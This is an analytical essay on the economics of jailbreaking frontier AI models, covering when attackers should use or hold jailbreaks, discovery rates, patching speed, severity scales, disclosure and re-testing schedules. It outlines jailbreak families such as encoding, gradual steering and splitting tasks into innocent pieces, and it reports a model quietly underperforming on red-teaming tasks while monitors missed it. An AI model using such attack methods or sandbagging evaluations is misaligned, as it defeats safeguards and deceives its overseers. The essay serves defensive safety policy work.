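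Let h be the jailbreak's half-life in months, so that its chance of still working halves every h months. Let T be the time AI capability takes to double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit of value, so a jailbreak worth 1 today is worth 2 after T months and 3 after 2T. The expected value of waiting Δ months is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/T)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the attacker's best delay, which is h/ln 2 − T, or zero if that is negative. The essay uses 4.3 months for T, based on estimates by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The best delay is then about 13 months for a half-life of 12 months, and about a day for a half-life of three months.

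The exact doubling time, T, matters little for long-lived jailbreaks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158, and that range changes the 13-month delay by only about a month either way. A doubling time of seven months, which METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, would shorten the delay to ten months. The recent trend is somewhat uncertain, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A larger problem is that the length of the programming tasks a model can complete is only a loose measure of its value to a criminal.

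The assumption about value has a much bigger effect. The essay acknowledges that value may grow faster or slower than it assumes. If value doubled each time capability did, the expected value would be 2^(Δ/T − Δ/h). An attacker whose jailbreak had a 12-month half-life should wait forever, and one whose jailbreak had a three-month half-life should use it immediately. The 13-month answer therefore depends on an assumed value curve that nobody has measured.

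Impatience also shortens the delay. In the 12-month example, waiting the full 13 months raises the expected value to 1.9 times today's, but waiting six months already raises it to 1.7 times. An attacker who values money 5% less for every month of delay should wait only about five months. Most criminals presumably need money soon, so long waits are more plausible for governments.

The model also assumes that a jailbreak can be used only once. Someone who can use it quietly this year and again next year doesn't have to choose between using it now and waiting. If several groups have the same jailbreak, each also has a reason to use it before another group exposes it. No one has measured h for secret jailbreaks. The essay mentions a median of about five years for secret software exploits, which would imply a wait of nearly seven years. That seems far too long for jailbreaks, because a single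 update to GPT-3.5 stopped most of the community prompts that had worked on it.

There is little direct evidence that attackers are saving their best jailbreaks for later. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says that none of the misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's replies). This could be because attackers were holding jailbreaks back, but also because the safeguards worked, Anthropic missed the successful attacks, or weaker models were good enough for most crimes. The report covers selected notable cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

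Withholding affects the public record more than the estimates from bounties. If attackers keep half of their finds secret, the true number is twice the public one, and if they keep nine-tenths secret, it is ten times as high. A bounty estimate multiplies the bounty's hourly discovery rate by attackers' hours, so it includes the jailbreaks they keep secret. It needs correcting only if the bounty's participants kept finds secret. If half of the successful participants did, the central estimate would fall from 17 days to about nine.

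### Estimated rates for each class of jailbreak

For the loosest class of jailbreak, which counts any forbidden output, the attacks that already exist at launch matter more than how quickly people find new ones. 0DIN's public rankings list 492 of 1,385 catalogued exploits as successful on GPT-5.4 and 187 on Claude 4.5 Haiku, so a discovery curve for either model would start in the hundreds.

Estimates for narrow harmful jailbreaks vary widely because the sources differ on what counts as one. The public competition before Fable 5's release produced two in about 1,000 hours, while counting Trajectory Labs's disputed exploits on Fable 5.1 gives one about every 18 hours.

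None of the trials is large enough to show whether the discovery of universal jailbreaks slows down on a frozen system. If the rate fell by half, from 20 finds in the first half of a trial to ten in the second, the drop would only just be statistically significant. With a first-half rate of one find per 1,736 hours, a trial would need about 69,000 hours to produce those numbers, forty times as many as the production-grade trial.

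The calendar rates in the table assume 100 skilled hours a day, except in the last row, which assumes one expert hour a day.

| Class of jailbreak | Effort per find | Calendar rate | Confidence | Any slowing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any forbidden output | About ten minutes for an expert with a known attack | Successes on the first day and every day after | High for the first day, low for the number of distinct attacks | None visible on moderately defended models, though easy requests run out on a fixed test set |
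| Narrow harmful, in a defended domain | 18 to 500 hours | Five a day to one every five days | Low, because the count depends on the definition | Unknown |
| Universal, in a heavily defended domain, found by bounty participants | 1,200 to 1,700 hours for attacks that answer at least six of eight questions | One every 12 to 17 days, but possibly anywhere from three days to two years | Low to moderate | Too few finds to tell |
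| Universal, in a heavily defended domain, found by a leading expert team | Six or seven hours in the best-known tests | About one a week | Moderate that such a team will succeed, low for the rate | No repeated measurements on one frozen system |

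## Patching a deployed model: speed, effect and cost

The harm a jailbreak can do depends partly on how long it keeps working. Suppose people find a serious one every two weeks. Attackers will usually have none that works if the developer blocks each within a day, but at least one if blocking takes a month. A developer has little control over who attacks its model, but it can decide how much effort to put into patching quickly.

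### From a report to a new filter

A patch starts when someone reports a jailbreak or the developer's own monitoring detects a harmful reply. Staff run the attack to confirm it works and see which model wrote the reply. They grade how dangerous the attack is and collect variants, because a classifier trained on a single prompt may miss rewordings of it. Then they retrain the classifier, check how many harmless requests the new version blocks, and release it.

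The longest delay may come before patching begins, because criminals don't report their jailbreaks. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that a developer can recognise a harmful reply afterwards, even if it could not do so in time to stop it. That is reasonable when the check is slow or needs a person, but less so when an attacker has split a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs did with Fable 5.1.

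Reproducing an attack takes time if it works on only one attempt in twenty, grading takes time if people disagree about the output, and checking for false alarms is hard to speed up. When Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier in the summer of 2026, it spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining and verifying the result. The June cyber fix came about 19 days after Amazon's finding reached the White House, though talks with the government probably took up some of that time.

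Developers change a model's filters sooner than its weights because a filter classifier is small and they can restore the old one if the new one causes problems. New weights might change how the model writes code or answers medical questions, so the developer would have to repeat much of its testing. Customers who request a model by its exact name also expect its weights to stay the same.

The discovery rates estimated from Anthropic's bounties give a rough idea of how much patching speed matters. If attackers find jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and each works for D days before a patch stops it, then an average of λD jailbreaks work at any moment, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − e^(−λD). The table uses the production-grade system's rate of high-risk vulnerabilities and assumes 100 skilled attacker-hours a day.

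| Days from discovery to patch | One find every 17 days (central estimate) | One every 3 days (fast end) | One every 1.9 years (slow end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 33% | 89% | 1% |
| 19 | 67% | Over 99% | 3% |
| 30 | 82% | Over 99% | 4% |

At the central estimate of how often new jailbreaks appear, patching in a week instead of a month cuts the share of time attackers have a working jailbreak from 82% to 33%. At the slowest rate, patching speed hardly matters because there is rarely anything to patch, while at the fastest, even a week is far too slow. Patching time starts when an attacker finds the jailbreak, so a developer that patches within 24 hours of a report may still be in the bottom row if the report came late.

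### Learning from one example

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid patching as a strategy in its own right, after people had publicly broken some of the best fixed defences within hours of their release. They built a benchmark from six families of attack, in which the attacker has another AI model refine the prompt, hides the request inside a writing or coding task, persuades the model to adopt new rules, fills the prompt with examples of compliance, steers a conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject, or encodes the request. For each family they also withheld a variant from the defence, such as the same trick with a different encoding.

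The defence was a classifier that read incoming requests to three models, GPT-4o and two small downloadable ones. It learned from a few successful attacks in each jailbreak family, sometimes only one. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per family, each with a different harmful request, as further examples for the classifier to learn from.

The best of the five defences retrained the classifier on this material. With one example per family, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Automatically written text-matching rules also did well on the familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants than retraining did. Rewording had similarly got many old prompts past OpenAI's November 2023 safeguard.

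The imitations account for most of the benefit. The classifier retrained with them let through about 1.3% of attacks on average, familiar ones and variants combined, compared with 12% when it was retrained without them. Using a much larger model to write the imitations reduced the attack success rate by about a further 40%, although the improvement was uneven. A developer can therefore strengthen a classifier substantially with one good report and some inexpensive computing.

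The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before, but this result probably makes it look a little better than it is. Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its earlier level, and they drew the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection of chats. They acknowledge that some of the classifier's apparent accuracy may come from fitting that collection.

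### Attackers who try again

The unseen variants in this benchmark were fixed, but a real attacker whose prompt stops working can study the new filter and change the prompt again. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the patching works may design attacks around it.

Even a 15-fold reduction in success rate is less protection than it sounds against an attacker with automated tools, who would need about 15 times as many attempts if attempts are independent. The AI agent in *AutoRISE* spent about seven cents per successful prompt on moderately defended models, so a similar reduction would raise the price to about a dollar. On a hosted service, the extra failures probably matter more than the extra money, because they make a ban more likely.

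Nobody was attacking the weekly retrained detector in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, so the evidence on how attackers adapt to defenses comes mostly from later expert testing. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its strategy to Fable 5's launch safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI worked to block the earlier ones.

A patch seems to delay attackers this skilled by days. That is little benefit if the patch took weeks to make, but an attacker has to repeat those days of expert work after every update, and most people who use jailbreaks only copy them. The UK AI Security Institute attributes recent progress in safeguards to changes including better training and monitoring and greater effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks, but it doesn't separate their effects.

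How much harm an attacker can do in the few days before a patch depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best when each failure does little harm and serious misuse takes a long series of exchanges. Hacking often fits, so a patch can interrupt an attack partway through. Biological misuse may not, because a single conversation could give someone usable instructions for a weapon, and blocking the jailbreak the next morning wouldn't take them back.

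### Which jailbreaks to fix first

A developer that receives many jailbreak reports needs a way to rank them. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, written with feedback from industry partners and the government. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

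| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do the same with existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single software flaw | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or easy to find |

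A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, however widely it works. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but never lower. They may raise it, for instance, if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that remain unfixed. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It also said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

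Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. In its hypothetical, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

That rule is sensible, but because the comparison includes other companies' models, a jailbreak of Fable 5 can become less severe when another company releases a capable model with poor safeguards. The rule also largely settles the argument over Amazon's finding in Anthropic's favour. Weaker models could produce the same exploit code, so the capability gain would be at or near zero, even though a White House adviser called the finding serious. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* addresses competitors' poor safeguards more directly by proposing a minimum standard made up entirely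 of defences that some developers already use.

Discoverability is the hardest axis to score. A secret jailbreak gets a zero if the person who reported it is trustworthy, but someone else could still find it.

The rival scheme from CNAS rates jailbreaks by depth, meaning whether they work for a single reply, through a conversation, or over a long task that the model carries out itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for this. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of ten, with 40% of the weight on how many models and vendors a technique affects. A severe jailbreak of one company's model could therefore score below a milder one that works on every vendor's models. That weighting makes sense for a firm that buys jailbreaks of many models, but less so for a developer deciding how urgently to respond.

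Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual severity score for software flaws, and in two later systems for setting priorities. Severity alone was never quite enough to decide which software flaws to fix first, because many flaws with high scores go unexploited. The last two axes on which Anthropic scores jailbreaks partly address this by covering how easily a jailbreak could spread and be used.

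Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has since proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make it easier to compare how quickly companies fix equally serious jailbreaks, if they publish the dates.

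### What stricter filters cost

Most people who trigger a safeguard classifier have done nothing wrong. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, ten of them serious attempts at misuse. Anthropic's updated first-generation classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean about 3,800 more blocked requests a day at this service. Even if those included all ten misuse attempts, the classifiers would block nearly 380 harmless requests for each one.

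Wrongly blocked requests can build up as patches are added. If a developer adds a separate filter for every new jailbreak, and each wrongly blocks one in a thousand ordinary requests, twenty filters could block up to 2% of ordinary traffic. Retraining a single classifier while holding its refusal rate steady, as Peng and colleagues did, avoids this build-up. But if the new version has to block more attacks without blocking more requests overall, it may let through some that the old version caught, so the developer has to rerun the old attacks to check.

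In an extreme case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Users asking about lab results or symptoms got answers from a weaker model. The August 2026 update cut these biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model (by then Claude Opus 5), so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

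Published safety scores have often left out whether models still answer harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A model can't score well on an index like this by refusing everything.

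Loosening a filter should trigger new tests, much as tightening it should, because the system has changed. A narrower safety margin also gives less protection against weak jailbreaks, since an attack that moves a request only slightly past the filter's boundary could reach something dangerous. Retraining may offset this by making the classifier better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, but only a test would show whether it had.

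Anthropic verified that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include jailbreak success rates from before and after the change. In June, Anthropic promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks with the government for independent testing. That promise does not clearly cover this update, which was meant to reduce false alarms.

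If developers had to run a full round of expert testing before loosening any filter, they might leave clumsy filters in place to avoid it. A reasonable compromise is to rerun all known attacks automatically before loosening a filter, and to bring in experts when the change is large or the subject is as dangerous as biology. An 85% cut in fallbacks would meet both conditions.

### Reports that never arrive

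Patching depends on developers hearing about jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that developers often don't hear about them because researchers have nowhere safe to report them. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers and governments.

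They say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report one involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Neither company's agreement makes clear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

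Other developers may not reply at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to such silence, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but an understaffed inbox could also explain it.

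Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong tool because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found no way to describe a method and no assurance that anyone would act. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. *Rapid Response* supports them, at least for known families of attack. Google could fairly reply that blocking a family of prompts leaves the underlying weakness in the model.

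Anyone can report jailbreaks to Anthropic through the HackerOne programme it launched alongside the severity scale, without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure that followed the export-control order, and want the same terms for biology.

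Secrecy has a purpose, because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to everybody. Software researchers usually observe an embargo of a few months before publishing. The embargo can be shorter for a hosted model, because a new filter protects every user at once. But the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models, or on downloadable ones that nobody can fix, so publishing the full prompt may never be safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep prompts and harmful outputs secret indefinitely, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

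They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish how long each fix took. Parts of this exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement announced in March 2025, and in July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports to a coordination centre that has handled software flaws since 1988. Developers don't have to respond. CNAS would give the job to government, with a standing process that reproduces each attack and its variants and tests them on models across the industry. Published repair times would replace the guesses in the exposure table with data.

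### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that releases a model's weights can't patch the copies people have downloaded, and users can switch off any filter that comes with them. A safeguard therefore has to be part of the weights. Even then it may not last, because an attacker can keep training the model until the safeguard stops working, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains.

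A company that hosts an open-weight model can still put its own classifier in front of it and patch that, which protects against misuse of the hosted service but not of private copies. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a jailbreak to extract. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but it is unclear how precisely it works in practice. A developer can also offer a model only as a hosted service at first, and fix what attackers find before deciding whether to release the weights.

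Developers can also fix known weaknesses in a model's next version, but may not. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. Low-skill attackers succeeded at least 98% of the time in every dangerous domain tested.

Open-weight models also limit how long a patch to a hosted model is useful. In its report on models released up to October 2025, the UK institute cites estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap is still about that size, blocking a jailbreak keeps a new capability from most attackers for some months, until they can download a similarly capable model and remove its refusals. The institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. To prepare for hacking, they could use the stronger model to find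 and fix flaws in important software before attackers have anything as good.

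## How often to re-test a released model

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, so it has to keep looking for them after release. How soon a test goes out of date depends mainly on the rate at which people discover new jailbreaks. Two simple rules for calculating the time between tests from that rate give very different results.

### Two rules for the interval

The probability rule limits the chance that a new attack appears before the next test. If attackers find jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of r per day, the chance that they find none in T days is e^(−rT). To keep the chance of at least one below p, the developer needs

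T ≤ −ln(1 − p)/r

The central estimate from Anthropic's bounties was one high-risk vulnerability every 17 days, if attackers spend 100 skilled hours a day. To keep the probability p that attackers find one between tests at 10%, the developer would have to test every 1.8 days. Because the rate is uncertain, the interval could be anything from eight hours to about ten weeks.

The cost rule balances the price of testing against the harm from attacks that nobody has caught. Let C be the cost of a test, r the number of new attacks per month, and H the harm each undetected attack does per month. If every test finds all the new attacks and the developer fixes them at once, an attack works for half an interval on average. With tests every T months, the total monthly cost is

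C/T + rHT/2

Frequent tests raise the first term and rare ones raise the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2C/(rH))

If a test costs $20,000, attackers find two jailbreaks a month, and each jailbreak does $5,000 of harm a month, the best interval between tests is two months. Quadrupling the discovery rate only halves that interval, because the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate.

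The rules give different testing intervals even at nearly the same rate of discovery, since two finds a month is close to one every 17 days. Over two months, attackers would find four jailbreaks on average, with a 98% chance of finding at least one. A developer that follows the cost rule accepts this because each jailbreak does limited harm before the next test. The cost rule would give an interval as short as the probability rule's only if each attack were about 1,400 times as harmful, or each test 1,400 times cheaper.

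The probability rule therefore makes sense when a later patch can't undo the harm, as with biological weapons. The cost rule suits harm that builds up gradually and stops once the developer blocks the attack, which is true of much fraud and some hacking.

The cost rule is also less sensitive to a bad estimate. If the true discovery rate is six times what the developer assumed, the interval between tests will be about 2.4 times the optimal length, but the total cost will be only 43% above the minimum. Under the probability rule, the same mistake raises the chance of a new attack between tests from 10% to 47%.

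Both rules assume that a test catches every working attack, and no real test does. If each test catches only half of them, the best interval in the example falls from two months to about five weeks, and the total cost rises by nearly three-quarters. Real tests probably catch fewer than half. At the bounty rate for the production-grade classifiers, 100 hours of testing would have about a 6% chance of finding any high-risk vulnerability, though a leading expert team would do much better. A developer that needs 19 days to build a new filter, as Anthropic did in June 2026, also gains little by testing every two days. The two-day result is better treated as a reason to search continuously than as a schedule for human testers.

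### What developers have agreed to

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can sign voluntarily to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to give regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The report covers capabilities and safeguards, and the safeguards must withstand jailbreaking well enough to keep the risk acceptable.

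However, the company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the tools and access around it have not changed. A frozen model meets these conditions even while people learn to get past its safeguards.

Even with the exemption, the Code requires a company to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include new tools, serious incidents, near misses, and developments that undermine earlier tests. A universal jailbreak would presumably qualify, although the examples don't mention one. The Code does list weakened safeguards as a reason for a company to reassess its whole safety framework, which it must do at least once a year anyway.

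According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies do the full risk assessment before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. In between, they run lighter tests at points they choose and monitor how people use the model. Bug bounties are one suggested way to do that, but the Code doesn't require them.

Anthropic's main commitment is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, including how well their safeguards work. The schedule is set out in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is part of this cycle.

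A Risk Report doesn't have to include a new jailbreak test. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports if it releases a significantly more capable model, or determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new jailbreak of an old model does not trigger this requirement. The policy also commits Anthropic to red-teaming and bug bounties "for continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks", but sets no minimum amount of either.

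OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their main reviews to launches. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a report on safeguards before the company deploys a model with high capability in an area such as biology. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability level. The companies' first frameworks also called for testing when effective computing power doubled at OpenAI or grew sixfold at Google DeepMind, but an unchanged model would never meet either threshold.

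Government testing has no public timetable. The UK AI Security Institute tests capabilities and safeguards and had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025, but it depends on developers' cooperation. Its comparison of ten minutes with seven hours was between two different models, so it doesn't show how either one held up over time. In the United States, Anthropic has promised officials early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It has also promised to share the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks, which is the closest these arrangements come to re-testing a model in response to a jailbreak.

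| Arrangement | Interval or trigger | Does it cover safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Six months, unless the model is unchanged, and whenever the safety case no longer holds | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 policy | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for more capable models | Yes, but with no minimum amount of jailbreak testing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Before deployment of a model with high capability | Yes |
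| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Before external launch of a model at a critical capability level | Yes, through the safety case |
| UK AI Security Institute | By arrangement with developers | Yes |
| US government testing of Anthropic's models | Before major releases, and after new safeguards for significant jailbreaks | Yes |

Most of these arrangements cover safeguards, but the timing of reviews leaves a gap. Launches and growing capabilities prompt most of the reviews, while a released model's safeguards can weaken without either.

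### Deadlines in software security

Software companies have worked with fixed deadlines for years, but those deadlines are for fixing known flaws rather than looking for new ones. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, or seven days if attackers are already exploiting it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In 2021, it ordered federal civilian agencies to patch newer flaws on the list within two weeks by default and older ones within six months.

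Pressure from public disclosure seems to make vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the vulnerabilities it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though they may have been getting faster anyway.

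The evidence on CISA's deadlines is more mixed. In 2024 the security firm Bitsight found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. Even 174 days is far longer than the two-week deadline. CISA's order doesn't bind most of those organisations, and flaws on the list get more publicity, so the deadline can't explain the whole difference.

A 90-day deadline would be too generous for the filters on a hosted model. At a rate of one every 17 days, attackers would find about five more high-risk vulnerabilities before the deadline for the first passed. Under the EU Code, a developer can't delay publication of an independent evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. Working prompts for dangerous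 biology would probably fall under that exception, but a general description of the weakness might not.

Whatever its length, a repair deadline starts only when somebody reports a flaw, which is why developers need re-testing as well.

### Testing by the calendar

Fixed dates are easy for outsiders to check, and they prevent a developer from putting off a test indefinitely because nothing seems to have gone wrong. But the usual intervals are long given how quickly attackers are estimated to find new vulnerabilities. At the central estimate, attackers would find about 11 high-risk vulnerabilities in six months, though at the slowest plausible rate there would be only about a one-in-four chance of their finding any.

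Fixed dates can also make tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that its early policy required capability evaluations every three months and that it once finished a round three days late. The extra time had produced better evaluations, so Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Rushed jailbreak tests could be even more misleading, because testers who run out of time find fewer jailbreaks, which makes the safeguards look stronger. A rule that sets test dates should therefore also set a minimum amount of testing effort.

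Searching for attacks that aren't on the existing list is the part of a re-test worth repeating. Replaying the known attacks is the easiest way to meet a deadline, but it is also the most likely to give false reassurance. If the model hasn't changed, a replay adds almost nothing to the previous result.

Standard sets of harmful requests have a similar limit. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), by staff at the data company Scale AI, reports results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of them, while the two best closed models did so on less than 1%. Such a set helps tell weak models from strong ones. But once a model fails on less than 1% of the prompts, repeating the test would mostly reveal only large failures and could miss the single gap that an attacker with a new method needs.

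Replaying old attacks is still worthwhile after a filter change. A developer could publish its results on old attacks and reworded versions of them separately from the hours it spent looking for new ones, so that readers don't mistake replays for new searches.

### Testing after a trigger

Re-testing in response to specific events puts the effort where the risk has probably changed. The most obvious trigger is a new family of attack. When someone reports a technique that works on one model, the developer should try it on all its other released models and, with permission, on other companies' models. Amazon's report on Fable 5 prompted new tests of that model's safeguards.

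Filter changes, new tools and wider access should also trigger a test. A model that could only answer questions at launch might later be able to run code, and a jailbreak that once produced only advice could then get the model to carry out part of an attack. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model the way attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having security experts judge what it builds. Under the EU Code, if a deliberate change to a model calls for an updated report, the company must complete the full assessment before releasing the change.

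Developers are most likely to overlook the need to re-test when a stronger attacking model becomes available. Attackers with better AI would find jailbreaks faster even if the released system and its safeguards stayed the same. Developers release new models every few months, so testing all the older ones against each new attacker would mean re-testing them every few months, at irregular intervals.

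A trigger for re-testing fails if nobody notices the event, as when a group finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it secret. A developer also has some incentive to decide that a report is too minor to count, especially if a full test would delay a product. Writing the triggers down in advance would help with the second problem but not the first.

### Continuous testing and standing bounties

Automation has made constant searching much more practical. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

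智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares human testers with Anvil, a system built on Claude that finds jailbreaks. In one biology bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. Across 24 biology comparisons, Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that Anvil took under 48 hours.

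Anvil also broke through the safeguards in 24 combinations of hacking task and model, taking between 30 minutes and 3.5 hours. In a third test, it needed 435 requests to get a model to leak a substantial part of its private reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200.

Anthropic both built Anvil and ran the comparison, and its engineers presumably know more about the classifiers than outsiders do. Still, the gap is so large that discovery rates based on human bounties probably understate how quickly a well-equipped attacker could now find jailbreaks. If attackers had something like Anvil, they would make finds far more often than once every 17 days.

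The developer's main concern is to find each attack before attackers do. Suppose both sides are searching at random for the same hidden jailbreak. The developer finds it first half the time if the two sides search equally effectively, and 90% of the time if it is nine times as effective. If attackers spend 100 hours a day searching, reaching 90% would take 900 hours of equally skilled human work a day, or more than 110 full-time testers. An automated system could plausibly do an equivalent amount of testing.

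That calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because a person with an unusual idea may search where an automated system never does. A standing bounty is useful mainly for this reason, even if its participants find fewer jailbreaks than the automated system. It also gives someone who stumbles on a jailbreak a place to report it.

The automated attacker may also underperform on purpose. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A year earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no case of a model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming.

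A test can find no jailbreaks either because the safeguard is strong or because the attacker held back. A developer could tell which by planting known weaknesses in a private copy of the system and checking how many the attacker finds. This would also measure the share of attacks a test catches, which the cost rule needs and developers otherwise have to guess.

OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the system works too well to release. Withholding it is a sensible precaution, because a good automated attacker is itself dangerous, but it leaves smaller companies without the best tool for testing their own models.

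### Choosing a policy

The cost of re-testing matters much less to a leading developer than to a small one. If skilled testers charge $200 an hour, a 74-hour round, like the expert test of Fable 5.1, costs about $15,000. A 1,736-hour trial costs about $350,000, or $1.4 million a year if run every quarter. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay that to protect a model that might help someone build a weapon, but a start-up might not be able to.

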